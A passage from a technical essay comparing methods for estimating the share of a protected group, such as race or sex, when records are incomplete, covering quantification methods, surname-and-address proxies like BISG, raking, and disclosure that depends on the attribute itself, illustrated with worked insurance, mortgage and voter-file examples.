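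Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Saerens and two colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2002, re-estimates the share in rounds. It starts from the complete-record share $s_0$. In each round it adjusts every prediction to what it would be if the current estimate $s_t$ were the true share, and then averages:

$$s_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\frac{s_t}{s_0}\,\hat p(X_i)}{\frac{s_t}{s_0}\,\hat p(X_i) + \frac{1 - s_t}{1 - s_0}\,(1 - \hat p(X_i))}.$$

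In the first round both ratios equal 1, so the result is the averaged-prediction estimate. Later rounds of EM move the share further in the direction of averaging's correction until it settles. This extra correction may or may not be warranted.

### What has to stay the same

Averaging needs covariate shift, so that $p(x)$ stays the same. Adjusted count and EM need prior probability shift, also called label shift. Under this assumption the group's share may differ between the complete records and the portfolio, but the covariates within each group have the same distribution in both:

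$$P(X = x \mid A = a, R = 1) = P(X = x \mid A = a).$$

The classifier's error rates among people who disclosed their sex apply to the whole portfolio only if the women who disclosed have the same mix of ages, addresses and policies as all the women in the portfolio, and likewise for the men.

The insurer with 3,000 broker customers and 7,000 online customers shows what happens when an analyst picks the wrong assumption. The protected group's true share is 45% in all three disclosure patterns. In the first, as before, 10% of broker customers and 30% of online customers disclose. In the second, 10% of group members and 30% of non-members disclose, whatever their channel. In the third, non-members disclose at the first pattern's rate for their channel, and group members disclose at half that rate.

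| Estimate of the share | Disclosure depends on channel | Disclosure depends on group | Disclosure depends on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-record share | 36.3% | 21.4% | 22.1% |
| Classify and count | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Averaging | 45% | 25.9% | 32.4% |
| Adjusted count | 110% | 45% | 110% |
| EM | 100% | 45% | 100% |

When disclosure depends on the channel, averaging gives exactly the right share, while adjusted count gives an impossible one, above 100%. The classifier labels broker customers as members and online customers as non-members, so it puts 30% of the portfolio in the group. But broker customers make up only 27.6% of the known members and 3.9% of the known non-members, and no mixture of the two contains 30% broker customers. EM gives 100%, the highest share it can return.

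When disclosure depends only on group membership, the fitted probabilities fall below the true ones, from 80% to 57.1% for brokers and from 30% to 12.5% for online customers, and averaging them removes less than a fifth of the error. The classifier's error rates do not change. It still assigns 53.3% of group members and 10.9% of other people to the group, so the estimated share is (30 − 10.9)/(53.3 − 10.9), or 45%. EM's estimates rise through 25.9%, 29.8% and 32.9% before reaching the same 45%, and EM also recovers the true probabilities.

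Neither assumption describes disclosure perfectly. Under prior probability shift, people may withhold their ethnicity because of their ethnicity, but how the organisation asked can have no separate effect. This fails if a lender collects race more often in branches than online, unless every group uses the two channels in the same proportions. Under covariate shift, the channel can affect disclosure as long as it is on file, but reluctance can't differ between groups. Fabris and colleagues cite a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and Black patients were less comfortable on average than white ones. Real disclosure probably mixes the two kinds of shift, as in the third column, where averaging removes some of the error and the methods built for prior probability shift make it much worse. Different rates could reverse that ranking, for instance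 if the channel had only a slight effect.

An analyst usually can't tell prior probability shift from covariate shift using the data. However, when there are plenty of records, chance alone is unlikely to produce an adjusted count far outside 0 to 100%, so such a result is evidence against prior probability shift, though not evidence for covariate shift.

### Calibration and the origin of labels

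Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, compared these methods on collections of text. They argued that nearly all earlier work had assumed prior probability shift without asking whether it was reasonable, and they distinguished two kinds of label. An intrinsic label, such as the author's identity, exists before the text and shapes it. An extrinsic label is a reader's judgement of the text, such as whether a news article frames an issue in economic terms. If readers respond only to the words, the probability of an extrinsic label given the text should stay the same when the mix of texts changes, a situation called covariate shift.

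Card and Smith's experiments used two datasets with extrinsic labels and two with intrinsic labels. The extrinsic labels were the framing of news articles and whether Amazon customers found a review helpful. The intrinsic labels were the city of a Yelp review and the sentiment of a tweet, as indicated by an emoticon that the dataset's creators had removed. Card and Smith trained on data from one period and estimated shares in a later one, so the change in the mix occurred naturally.

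All the methods used logistic regression on words and phrases, with a penalty to limit overfitting. Card and Smith's proposal changes only how the analyst sets the penalty's strength. The analyst sorts held-out documents into bins by predicted probability and chooses the strength that brings predictions closest to the observed frequencies, rather than the strength that classifies the documents best. The analyst then averages the predictions as usual.

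On the extrinsic datasets, this version of averaging had the lowest mean error at every sample size, and adjusted count did worse than plain classify and count. On the intrinsic datasets, no method was reliably best. On all four datasets, classify and count did worse on average than assuming that the share had not changed. So did averaging when the analyst had only 500 labelled documents and had tuned the model for classification. The paper plots the errors but doesn't list the averages. Tuning matters because too strong a penalty pulls the averaged estimate towards the share in the labelled set.

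Checking calibration on held-out labelled records does not fully protect against this. Card and Smith point out that a model that predicts the overall share for everyone is perfectly calibrated on the labelled sample, which is why they don't optimise for calibration alone. But a strong enough penalty produces such a model, so an analyst who tries a wide range of penalties could still choose it.

In a side experiment with one day of tweets, Card and Smith trained on a set that was 62.5% positive and varied the test set's positive share from 45% to 80% by dropping positive or negative tweets. Adjusted count easily beat averaging when the training and test shares differed greatly, as theory predicts, because dropping tweets by label creates prior probability shift. Much of the earlier literature had tested methods this way. Card and Smith doubted that it was a good substitute for real changes,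 because the natural changes in their Yelp and Twitter data were mostly small and adjusted count had no advantage there.

Their distinction between labels doesn't transfer neatly to protected attributes, because the complete records are a subset of the portfolio rather than a population that arose separately. The choice of estimator therefore depends on how people came to be in the subset. A customer's sex is intrinsic in their sense, since it comes before occupation or choice of policy and may influence both, and this would seem to favour adjusted count. But if only the sales channel affects who discloses, $p(x)$ is the same in the subset and the whole portfolio, whether sex influences the covariates or the other way round.

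Card and Smith also simulated a case where the analyst can label a random sample of the target documents. Counting the labels in that sample beat averaging at every sample size, even though the averaging model had the right form and the right penalty. Text has thousands of features, which makes $p(x)$ hard to learn, so an insurer with a dozen covariates should lose less accuracy by modelling instead of counting.

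### Five ways of disturbing the data

Fabris and colleagues ran the largest comparison on protected attributes, with more than 700,000 estimates. They used three public datasets: Adult (45,222 people from a US census survey, with sex hidden), COMPAS (5,278 criminal defendants in Florida, with race hidden) and CreditCard (30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank, with sex hidden). They removed the Adult column that recorded people as "husband" or "wife", which would have revealed their sex.

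They split each dataset into three equal parts. They used the first part to train a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as predicting who has a high income. The second part kept the protected attribute and served as the labelled set. They hid the attribute in the third part and estimated the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. To do this, they estimated group shares separately among accepted and rejected people, then combined these shares using Bayes' rule.

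The five protocols disturb the data in different places. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap on the Adult dataset, in percentage points. "No change" means assuming that the shares in the labelled set also hold in the test set.

| What the researchers disturbed | No change | Classify and count | Averaging | Adjusted count | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares in the test set | 39.7 | 38.2 | 29.9 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
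| Group shares in the labelled set | 29.5 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Size of the labelled set | 1.3 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Sample used to train the decision model | 0.8 | 11.2 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Outcomes used to train the decision model | 0.9 | 15.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Fabris and colleagues designed the second protocol with non-response in mind. They drew 500 accepted and 500 rejected people for the labelled set, and varied the share of men in one of these halves from 10% to 90%. The true gap was about 30 points. Averaging missed it by a mean of 21 points, and EM by 8. The third protocol shrinks the labelled set by random draws, to as few as 1,000 people, so it resembles data missing completely at random. Averaging does very well there, but so does assuming no change. The last two protocols disturb the model whose fairness is in question and have little to do with disclosure.

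None of the five makes disclosure depend on covariates alone, the case averaging is designed for. The first two select people by the protected attribute within each decision. Fabris and colleagues also estimated shares within each decision, so prior probability shift held there, as EM requires. Their conclusion that averaging is biased when the labelled and test sets have different group shares is too broad, because the shares also differ in the insurer's first pattern of disclosure (36% and 45%), where averaging is exactly right.

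To check how much EM gained from those separate estimates, they also fitted a single attribute model to accepted and rejected people together. Selection then depended on both the decision and the protected attribute, much as in the third column of the insurer's table. EM and probabilistic adjusted count became much less accurate and could do worse than classify and count, while averaging barely changed. An organisation that doesn't know which covariates affect disclosure is in a similar position, so it can't expect the errors of 5 to 8 points in the table.

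Even with the right assumption, EM can fail if the predicted probabilities are poor. The next table shows average errors, again in percentage points, for the non-response protocol on all three datasets. The last two columns show results with a support vector machine instead of logistic regression. Its raw scores are not probabilities and need converting.

| Dataset | Averaging | Adjusted count | EM | Averaging, support vector machine | EM, support vector machine |
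|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 21.3 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 24.2 | 9.5 |
| COMPAS | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 29.7 |
| CreditCard | 20.4 | 53.5 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 44.5 |

Adjusted count did badly on COMPAS and CreditCard because it has to estimate two error rates from few records and then divide by their difference, which is small when the covariates predict the attribute weakly. Averaging is steadier, but mostly because it makes only a small correction. On CreditCard its error is 20.4 points, barely below the 21.0 from assuming no change.

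Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain why EM depends so heavily on the classifier in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. Under prior probability shift, they show, EM gives the right share in large samples if the classifier is calibrated on the labelled data and its average predictions differ between the groups. EM then makes better use of the data than adjusted count, which loses information by reducing each probability to a guess. In their experiments on synthetic and image data, EM's mean squared error could be two to ten times lower than that of adjusted count. The analyst can check the calibration EM needs on the labelled records, whereas averaging needs calibration on the portfolio, which the analyst cannot check without the missing labels.

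These tables report errors only in the gaps between groups, so we can't tell from them how far off the group shares were. A small error in one share can greatly change a gap, as in the earlier lender example. Fabris and colleagues plot errors in the shares for classify and count, probabilistic adjusted count and EM, but not for averaging. Their results are good evidence that averaging fails when people select themselves by group, but weak evidence of how large the error is in a portfolio's overall share.

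### A comparison under both shifts

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, tested methods under both kinds of shift. The paper first proves that three problems are equivalent: calibrating a classifier to a new population, estimating a group's share in it, and predicting the classifier's accuracy there. A perfect solution to one gives perfect solutions to the other two. For example, if $n_q$ people in the portfolio have a predicted probability of $q$ and the model is calibrated on the portfolio, exactly $q\,n_q$ of them are members, so the sum of everyone's predictions equals the number of members. Conversely, someone who could estimate the share in any subset could estimate it among people with the same prediction and use the result as their calibrated probability.

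For prior probability shift, Moreo used ten tabular datasets and four types of classifier, and drew test samples of 250 records with positive shares from 0 to 100%. The best methods overall were EM, probabilistic adjusted count and KDEy, a newer method that matches the distribution of predictions in the test sample to a mixture of the two groups' distributions. With logistic regression on a dataset of white wines, their average errors in the share were 4 to 5 points, against 23 for classify and count. But on a dataset about yeast proteins, where the shift was also of the type EM assumes, EM's error rose from 11 points with logistic regression to 51 with naive Bayes, a classifier known for badly calibrated probabilities.

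To test covariate shift, Moreo trained language models to recognise positive reviews from one website and tested them on samples that gradually mixed in reviews from another. Averaging beat EM, probabilistic adjusted count and KDEy, and even classify and count tended to beat those three. The best method averaged predictions that had been recalibrated with TransCal, which weights labelled records to resemble the test sample. The same method was among the worst under prior probability shift, where the ranking was almost reversed. Moreo concludes that an analyst should be quite sure which shift is present before choosing a method.

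That conclusion fits the theory, but the covariate-shift experiment is a weaker test of averaging than it appears. All three collections of reviews are half positive and half negative, so the true share stayed close to 50%, as in the training data, however Moreo mixed them. A method that always estimated 50% would have been wrong by only about 2.5 points on average, because of chance variation in samples of 250. The experiment therefore favours methods that leave a correct share unchanged, and provides little evidence about whether they can correct a biased one. It may also make TransCal look better than it is. In the prior probability shift experiments, where always estimating 50% would give an average error of 25 points, TransCal's errors were mostly between 15 and 24, as one would expect if it pulled predictions strongly towards the middle.

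More recent work still concentrates on prior probability shift. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, report a method that consistently beat EM on two standard image collections. It first counts the predictions the classifier is most confident about, then works through the doubtful ones in order, updating the estimated shares after each. It assumes that the classifier is confident and right about most cases, which is reasonable for handwritten digits but not for guessing a customer's sex from an insurance file. Because the method ends by counting each person's most likely group, it could only estimate the insurer's share as 0%, 30% or 100%.

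Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, come closer to the problem of selective disclosure. Their running example is a hiring platform where only some candidates state their ethnicity, and they acknowledge that these candidates differ from the rest. They knew of no earlier quantification method that was robust to sample selection bias. They propose running a recruiter's search on the labelled candidates too, so that the same search selects both sets. This deals with selection by the search engine, but not with selection by disclosure, because the platform can't repeat the candidates' own decisions to disclose.

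### Who hides the labels

In all these experiments except Card and Smith's splits by date, the researcher chose how the two sets would differ, and that choice largely determined which method performed best. Selecting people by group favours EM and adjusted count, while selecting them by recorded covariates favours averaging. The experiments still show how large the errors become with real covariates and a few hundred or a few thousand labels, and how badly EM reacts to poor probabilities, which theory does not determine.

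An insurer could run the same kind of experiment on its own complete records. For example, it could hide labels more often for online customers and check whether averaging recovers the known share. A failure would reveal a poor attribute model, perhaps one that shrinks the effect of the channel too much. But a success would only confirm that the method works for the pattern of missing labels the insurer imposed. The experiment includes only customers who disclosed the attribute, so it leaves out those who refused and their reasons for refusing.

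## Comparison with recorded race: proxy models built from names and addresses

The hidden-label experiments all started with some people whose group was on record. Many organisations, including most US car lenders, have no such records, so they cannot fit their own attribute model. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) has the same problem with voters in Los Angeles, because California does not collect race or ethnicity when people register to vote.

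The usual substitute is a proxy model built from census tables. The analyst still averages $\hat p(x)$ over the portfolio, but $\hat p(x)$ now describes the US population, which may differ from the portfolio.

### How surname geocoding works

The standard proxy for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues introduced in 2009 for health plans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the version that the bureau (CFPB) then used to check non-mortgage lenders for discrimination. It has three main steps:

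1. Look up the person's surname in a census list of 151,671 surnames, which gives the percentage of people with that name in each of six racial and ethnic groups.
2. Find the person's neighbourhood, usually a census block group, and calculate what fraction of each group's US adults live there.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group, then divide by the sum over all groups so that the probabilities add up to one.

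For a person with surname $s$ living in area $g$, write $w_r = P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)$ for the product in the third step. The probability of belonging to group $r$ is then

$$\frac{w_r}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

CFPB gives the example of a person called Smith in California, using the whole state as the area for simplicity. Nationally, 73.35% of Smiths are white and 22.22% are Black. California is home to 7.91% of white adults and 6.03% of Black adults. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 5.80% for white and 1.34% for Black. The other four groups add 0.92%, for a total of 8.06%, so the probability that this Smith is Black is 1.34/8.06, or 16.6%. Adding location raises the probability of being Hispanic from 1.6% to 5.4%, because nearly 28% of Hispanic adults live in California.

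Bayes' rule requires $P(g \mid r, s)$, the chance that a person of that race *and surname* lives in the area. BISG uses $P(g \mid r)$ instead, which assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race. A version that adds first names assumes that first name, surname and address are all independent given race, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes. The assumption that surname and address are independent is false in some places. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese.

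Greengard and Gelman tested BISG's independence assumption by building its tables from the Florida voter file and predicting race for the same voters. The inputs were therefore exact, and any error had to come from the assumption. Statewide, the summed probabilities put the Black share at 14.3%, against 14.6% in the file, and the Hispanic share at 16.3%, against 16.0%. Errors within counties were much larger. BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. The assumption is therefore a minor concern for a portfolio spread across a state but a serious one if the portfolio is concentrated in a few small counties.

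### Customers differ from their neighbours

Real portfolios add another error, because people don't join them at random. Let $V = 1$ for people in the portfolio, and let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of group membership in the general population. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A = 1 \mid X = x, V = 1) = \frac{P(V = 1 \mid X = x, A = 1)\;p_0(x)}{P(V = 1 \mid X = x)}.$$

This is the earlier formula for disclosure, with joining the portfolio in place of disclosing the attribute. The proxy is right for the portfolio only if people with the same surname and address are equally likely to join whatever their race. Suppose Black residents are two thirds as likely to apply for a mortgage as other residents with the same surname and neighbourhood. If the proxy gives an applicant a 50% chance of being Black, the correct figure is then 40%.

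The racial makeup of applicants often differs from that of the general population. According to the CFPB, Black people were 12% of US adults in 2010 but 6% of mortgage applicants whose race was on record, and Hispanic people were 14% of adults but 7% of those applicants. BISG partly corrects for this by using addresses, since applicants tend to live in whiter neighbourhoods, but it cannot account for differences between applicants and their neighbours.

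Registered voters differ from other adults too. For 2020, Greengard and Gelman compare census data on adults, data on registered voters from a national survey (the Current Population Survey), and state voter files, where people state their own race.

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, all adults | 13.5% | 25.0% | 54.7% |
| Florida, registered voters in the survey | 14.1% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
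| Florida, voter file | 13.9% | 18.0% | 63.1% |
| North Carolina, all adults | 19.9% | 8.9% | 63.6% |
| North Carolina, registered voters in the survey | 22.7% | 5.2% | 66.2% |
| North Carolina, voter file | 20.4% | 2.9% | 72.8% |

### The mortgage comparison

Mortgage lenders must ask for race, so CFPB could test BISG on a sample of applications from 2011 and 2012. It left out applications with no recorded race, then dropped another 12%, almost all because the surname was not on the census list. That left 190,435 applications. The table compares the recorded shares with the summed probabilities and with two hard classifications, which count a person as a full member of a group if the probability is above 80% or above 50%. The percentages come from CFPB's counts.

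| | Recorded | Summed probabilities | Above 80% | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9% | 79.7% | 75.3% | 83.2% |
| Black | 6.2% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.6% |

The summed probabilities understate the white share by about three percentage points and overstate the others, as one would expect if applicants are whiter than their neighbours. They give 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the 11,871 the lenders recorded. The 80% rule is far worse, missing more than half of the Black applicants. CFPB cited the rule's undercount of Hispanic applicants in arguing for using the probabilities directly.

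For all four groups, the 50% rule, which the CFPB didn't discuss, comes closer to the recorded share than the summed probabilities do. This is luck, because counting each person in their most likely group favours the majority, and here that error offsets the proxy's underestimate of white applicants. In a portfolio less white than its neighbourhoods, the two errors would add together.

CFPB also sorted applicants into ten bands by their predicted probability of being Black. Multiplying everyone's odds of being Black by about 0.67 reproduces the total of 11,871 and comes within 15% of the recorded number in every band. The proxy's error therefore looks roughly like the result of prior probability shift from the census population, in which Black people are less likely to apply but those who do have surnames and addresses typical of Black people in that population.

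The pattern for white applicants is less regular. Among the 20,108 people with a BISG probability of being white below 10%, the expected number of white people was 506, but the lenders recorded 2,114. Surnames acquired by marriage and mistakes in the records could explain some of this gap. A single correction factor for the whole group would not fix it.

Recorded race is an imperfect benchmark, because lenders fill in some of it by sight or from the surname. Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB details differences in HMDA reporting on race* describes a CFPB working paper in which proxy probabilities agreed better with race identified by the lender than with race stated by the applicant. The differences were largest for Hispanic and Black applicants. A lender who guesses from a surname uses some of the same evidence as BISG, so their agreement partly reflects that shared evidence rather than the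 proxy's accuracy.

### Voter files

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, studied a commercial voter file from TargetSmart, which sells predicted race to political campaigns. Among 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, 22.7% were African-American. Summing the company's probabilities gives 19.0%, so the individual errors don't cancel out. Counting each voter as their most likely group (hard classification) gives 16.3%. This undercounts African-American voters by 28.2%, or 6.4 percentage points of the electorate; the paper's abstract mislabels the first figure as "28.2% points". Poor calibration accounts for 16.3 of the 28.2, and hard classification for the other 11.9.

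The second error would remain even if every probability were right. Dong and colleagues prove that, in that case, it is at most the average probability the model places on wrong groups. In 48 of the 50 states, counting produced fewer voters of colour than summing did.

Campaigns sometimes need one label per person, for instance to decide whom to contact. Dong and colleagues choose all the labels jointly so that their totals match the summed probabilities. In North Carolina, this lowered individual accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%. The method removes the error from classification but leaves all of the error in the probabilities, so its estimates of the shares are no better than those from summing.

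Averaging also did better than classification in Florida. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) applied standard BISG to the state's voter file. Assigning each voter to their most likely group overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. Across five racial categories, the mean absolute error was 2.3 points with classification and 1.0 with averaging.

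An analyst can't just subtract the usual error, because its direction changes from place to place. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (Decter-Frain, 2022) tested BISG on census tracts in four states. BISG estimated the white share well in Florida but overestimated it in California, Georgia and North Carolina. It tended to underestimate the Black share in the three southern states but overestimated it in California (where about a fifth of the voter file contains self-reported race). Adjusting the Black share upwards based on the southern results would have made the California estimate worse.

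Better name models help with calibration. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) compares five methods on voters and finds all of them reasonably well calibrated. The best method converts full names into lists of numbers, with similar names getting similar numbers. But even a more accurate name model includes no information about which people with a given name and address become customers.

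All these tests leave out voters who did not state their race. In North Carolina, Dong and colleagues excluded 2.3 million such people, about a quarter of the file.

### Recalibrating to known totals

If the analyst knows the portfolio's group totals from another source, they can force the proxy to match them. Greengard and Gelman do this by raking, a classical method for adjusting tables. They calculate BISG probabilities for every registered voter in a state, then scale each group's probabilities to sum to the group's known total. Some people's probabilities then no longer add up to one, so Greengard and Gelman rescale each person's probabilities and repeat both steps until the group totals match and each person's probabilities add up to one.

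Raking multiplies each voter's BISG probability for each group by a factor that is specific to the group but the same across the state, then rescales the probabilities. The EM method makes the same adjustment but estimates the new shares from the data, whereas raking takes them as given.

Raking reduced the mean absolute error of the county estimates from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina in 2020. Predictions for individual combinations of surname and county hardly changed. One measure of their error fell from 0.327 to 0.323 in Florida and rose from 0.382 to 0.383 in North Carolina.

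These tests favoured raking because they were set up to make the known totals correct. Greengard and Gelman took the totals from the Current Population Survey, then drew a subsample of each voter file with the same racial mix as the survey. (An alternative test adjusted the predictions instead to make the totals agree.) Without this step, raking to the survey would have put the Hispanic share of North Carolina voters at 5.2%, compared with 2.9% in the voter file. It isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth. Survey respondents sometimes say they are registered when they aren't, while voter files keep people who have moved away, and many North Carolina voters leave the race question blank.

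Raking is also circular for a portfolio's overall shares, because the estimate is whatever total the analyst supplied. It is useful for dividing a known total among branches, counties or accepted and rejected applicants. An insurer that doesn't know its overall share would have to use a total from another population, and the resulting estimate can be badly wrong. Raking the Florida voters in the table to the state's adult population would put the Hispanic share at 25% instead of 18%.

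### Proxies without a table of names

Most countries publish no table of surnames by ethnic group. Chasalow and colleagues instead use lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. The lists alone would be a poor guide to ethnicity. For example, their list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The method therefore uses the lists only to sort names into clusters, then infers what each cluster indicates about ethnicity from where its names occur.

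Suppose a group makes up 20% of one town and 60% of another, and names from a certain cluster belong to 14% of people in the first town and 34% in the second. If the group's members use these names equally often in both towns, and so do other people, two equations give the rates:

$$0.2a + 0.8b = 0.14, \qquad 0.6a + 0.4b = 0.34.$$

The solution is $a = 0.54$ and $b = 0.04$, so 54% of the group and 4% of everyone else have such a name. In the first town, a person with one of these names has a 0.108/0.14 = 77% chance of belonging to the group. On the Florida and North Carolina voter files, the method predicted race about as accurately as standard BISG, with similar calibration. Chasalow and colleagues also tested it on religious sects in Lebanon and on Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 US census.

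The method is less useful for estimating shares. In the first town, 14% of people have a 77% chance of membership and the other 86% have a 10.7% chance, which averages to the 20% the analyst started with. The average always matches the starting figure when the equations fit exactly. The averaged predictions reproduce the census composition of the places where customers live, and using names does not correct for any difference between customers and their neighbours. Standard BISG can do slightly better because its national name table provides independent evidence. In the mortgage sample, a proxy based on addresses alone put the Black share at 8.1%, and adding surnames lowered it to 7.5%, closer to the recorded 6.2%.

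### Correct shares with the wrong gap

Regulators usually want to know whether groups receive different outcomes, and a proxy can misestimate those differences even when it gives exactly the right share for each group. Greengard and Gelman note that a $98 million settlement between US authorities and the car lender Ally Financial was based partly on BISG, and critics argued that the method exaggerates disparities.

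Chen and colleagues analysed two ways to estimate a gap. One classifies people and compares approval rates between the classes. The other weights each applicant by the proxy probabilities. Let $Y$ be 1 if the lender approves the application. Even with a perfect proxy, the weighted estimate of a group's approval rate has a bias of

$$-\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(A, Y \mid X)\big]}{P(A = 1)}$$

in large samples. The covariance compares people with the same surname and address. If group members are more likely to be approved than such neighbours, weighting understates their approval rate, because it gives everyone in the neighbourhood the same mix of races whether approved or not.

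In a second version of their town, the rich neighbourhood still has 70 applicants of race *a* and 30 of race *b*, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves 70% of *a* and 80% of *b* in the rich area, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. Overall it approves 55% of *a* and 45% of *b*, a gap of 10 points. The proxy correctly puts each race at half of all applicants. But weighting gives approval rates of 59.2% and 40.8%, a gap of about 18 points, and classifying people by neighbourhood gives a gap of 46 points.

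If the lender instead favours race *a* by ten points within each neighbourhood, approving 80% against 70% in one and 30% against 20% in the other, the true gap is 30 points but the weighted estimate is about 22. This case is more troubling for an auditor because the estimate misses unequal treatment of otherwise similar neighbours.

Chen and colleagues found both kinds of error in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. When they used only addresses as the proxy, classification exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the classification threshold from 50% to 90% increased the exaggeration and left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%.

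Classification can also shrink the measured gap. Chasalow and colleagues show that this happens within a place if names have no effect on outcomes among people of the same race there. If 10% of the people classified as one race and 20% of those classified as the other are misclassified, the measured gap is 70% of the true one. The exaggeration that Chen and colleagues describe comes mainly from differences between places, because a neighbourhood's wealth affects both its approval rate and the race that the classifier assigns to its residents.

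A newer method called BIRDiE, by McCartan and colleagues, uses the same assumption about names to correct the estimated gap. Suppose that in one town, people whose surnames give them a 90% chance of belonging to a group have an approval rate of 51%, and people with a 10% chance have a rate of 59%. If surnames are related to approval only through race, the group's rate must be 50% and everyone else's 60%. With equal numbers of people with each kind of surname, weighting would give a gap of only 6.4 points instead of 10. The correction fails if, among people of the same race, the lender treats some surnames differently or surnames are related to income.

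Without an assumption of this kind, the data give only a range for the gap. In the version of the town where the true gap is 10 points, 73 people in the rich area and 27 in the poor one get loans. The proxy doesn't show which of them are of race *a*, so between 43 and 97 of the 100 applicants of race *a* could have received loans. Even though the shares are known exactly, the gap could be anything from 14 points in favour of *b* to 94 points in favour of *a*.

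### Repairing a proxy with a small sample

An organisation that can establish the true attribute for even a few hundred customers can estimate the proxy's error and subtract it, as in prediction-powered inference. In a rough calculation from CFPB's counts, a random sample of 1,000 people from a portfolio like the mortgage applicants would give a corrected Black share with a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points, compared with 0.76 from counting the sample alone. The proxy's own error was 1.3 points, so the correction would be worthwhile. With 200 people, the standard error would be 1.2 points, about as large as the error to be removed.

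Analysts could instead use the sample to estimate one adjustment factor per group, like the 0.67 for Black applicants. This also improves the individual probabilities, and it works well if the proxy's error is similar at every level of predicted probability. The sample allows only a rough check of this, since few people in it will have any given probability. Neither correction helps much with very small groups. Lenders recorded 0.13% of the mortgage applicants as American Indian or Alaska Native, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one.

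The sample must come from the portfolio itself. Decter-Frain trained machine-learning models on voters from three states and tested them on the fourth. When the fourth was California, the models gave Asian voters probabilities that were too low, probably because Asian voters are much rarer in the other three states. The sample also has to record race in the way the organisation wants to report it. For example, if loan officers labelled the sample, the proxy would be calibrated to race as loan officers perceive it.

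Above all, the organisation must choose the sample at random, or with known probabilities, and get an answer from nearly everyone it selects. Greengard and Gelman note that health researchers often have labels for a large percentage of the people they study, but that is not enough if the people with labels selected themselves. Suppose a proxy correctly gives each of 1,000 customers a 50% chance of being Black, and the company asks them all their race. If 20% of the Black customers and 40% of the others answer, the company gets 100 replies from Black customers and 200 from the others. Black customers then make up 33% of the replies, and a correction based on that share would lower the correct estimate of 50% by 17 points.

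## Real incomplete records: when disclosure depends on the attribute itself

The company in the last example could not tell from its 300 replies that Black customers had answered half as often as everyone else. It could have received the same replies if one third of its customers had been Black and all customers had been equally willing to answer.

### Two portfolios with the same records

For people with covariates $x$, the probability of belonging to the group combines the probability among those who disclosed and the probability among those who did not:

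$$p(x) = e(x)\,P(A = 1 \mid x, R = 1) + (1 - e(x))\,P(A = 1 \mid x, R = 0).$$

An organisation can estimate every term except the last probability. If the attribute is missing at random (MAR), that probability equals the corresponding one among people who disclosed the attribute, so the organisation can use their probability instead.

For the insurer with broker and online customers, MAR gives a share of 45%. The table compares that portfolio with a second one, in which members of group A are less willing to disclose than other customers in the same channel.

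| | Brokers, group A | Brokers, others | Online, group A | Online, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records in either portfolio | 240 | 60 | 630 | 1,470 |
| Customers if MAR holds | 2,400 | 600 | 2,100 | 4,900 |
| Customers in the second portfolio | 2,640 | 360 | 2,892 | 4,108 |
| Disclosure rate in the second portfolio | 9.1% | 16.7% | 21.8% | 35.8% |

Group A makes up 55% of the second portfolio. Both portfolios have 3,000 broker customers, 7,000 online customers and identical complete records, so the insurer cannot tell them apart with any test on its own file. It can see that disclosure differs between channels, which rules out data missing completely at random (MCAR), but it cannot narrow down the missingness mechanism any further. Pham, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Population‐calibrated multiple imputation for a binary/categorical covariate in categorical regression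 models*, note that any data set allows infinitely many models in which data are missing not at random (MNAR), and that analysts rarely know which is appropriate.

An analyst can still get a single answer by adding an assumption. Jiang and colleagues assume that the chance of a blank depends only on the person's group, and they estimate that chance while training a classifier. They also need a prior (a starting belief about the disclosure rates), because without one the model could swap men and women and fit equally well. In their example, the prior has 50% of men recorded as men, 10% recorded as women and 40% left blank. The estimates depend partly on such guesses. For the insurer, the assumption that only the group matters is also demonstrably wrong, because it leads to the impossible share of 110% that adjusted count gave earlier.

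### Who is missing from real records

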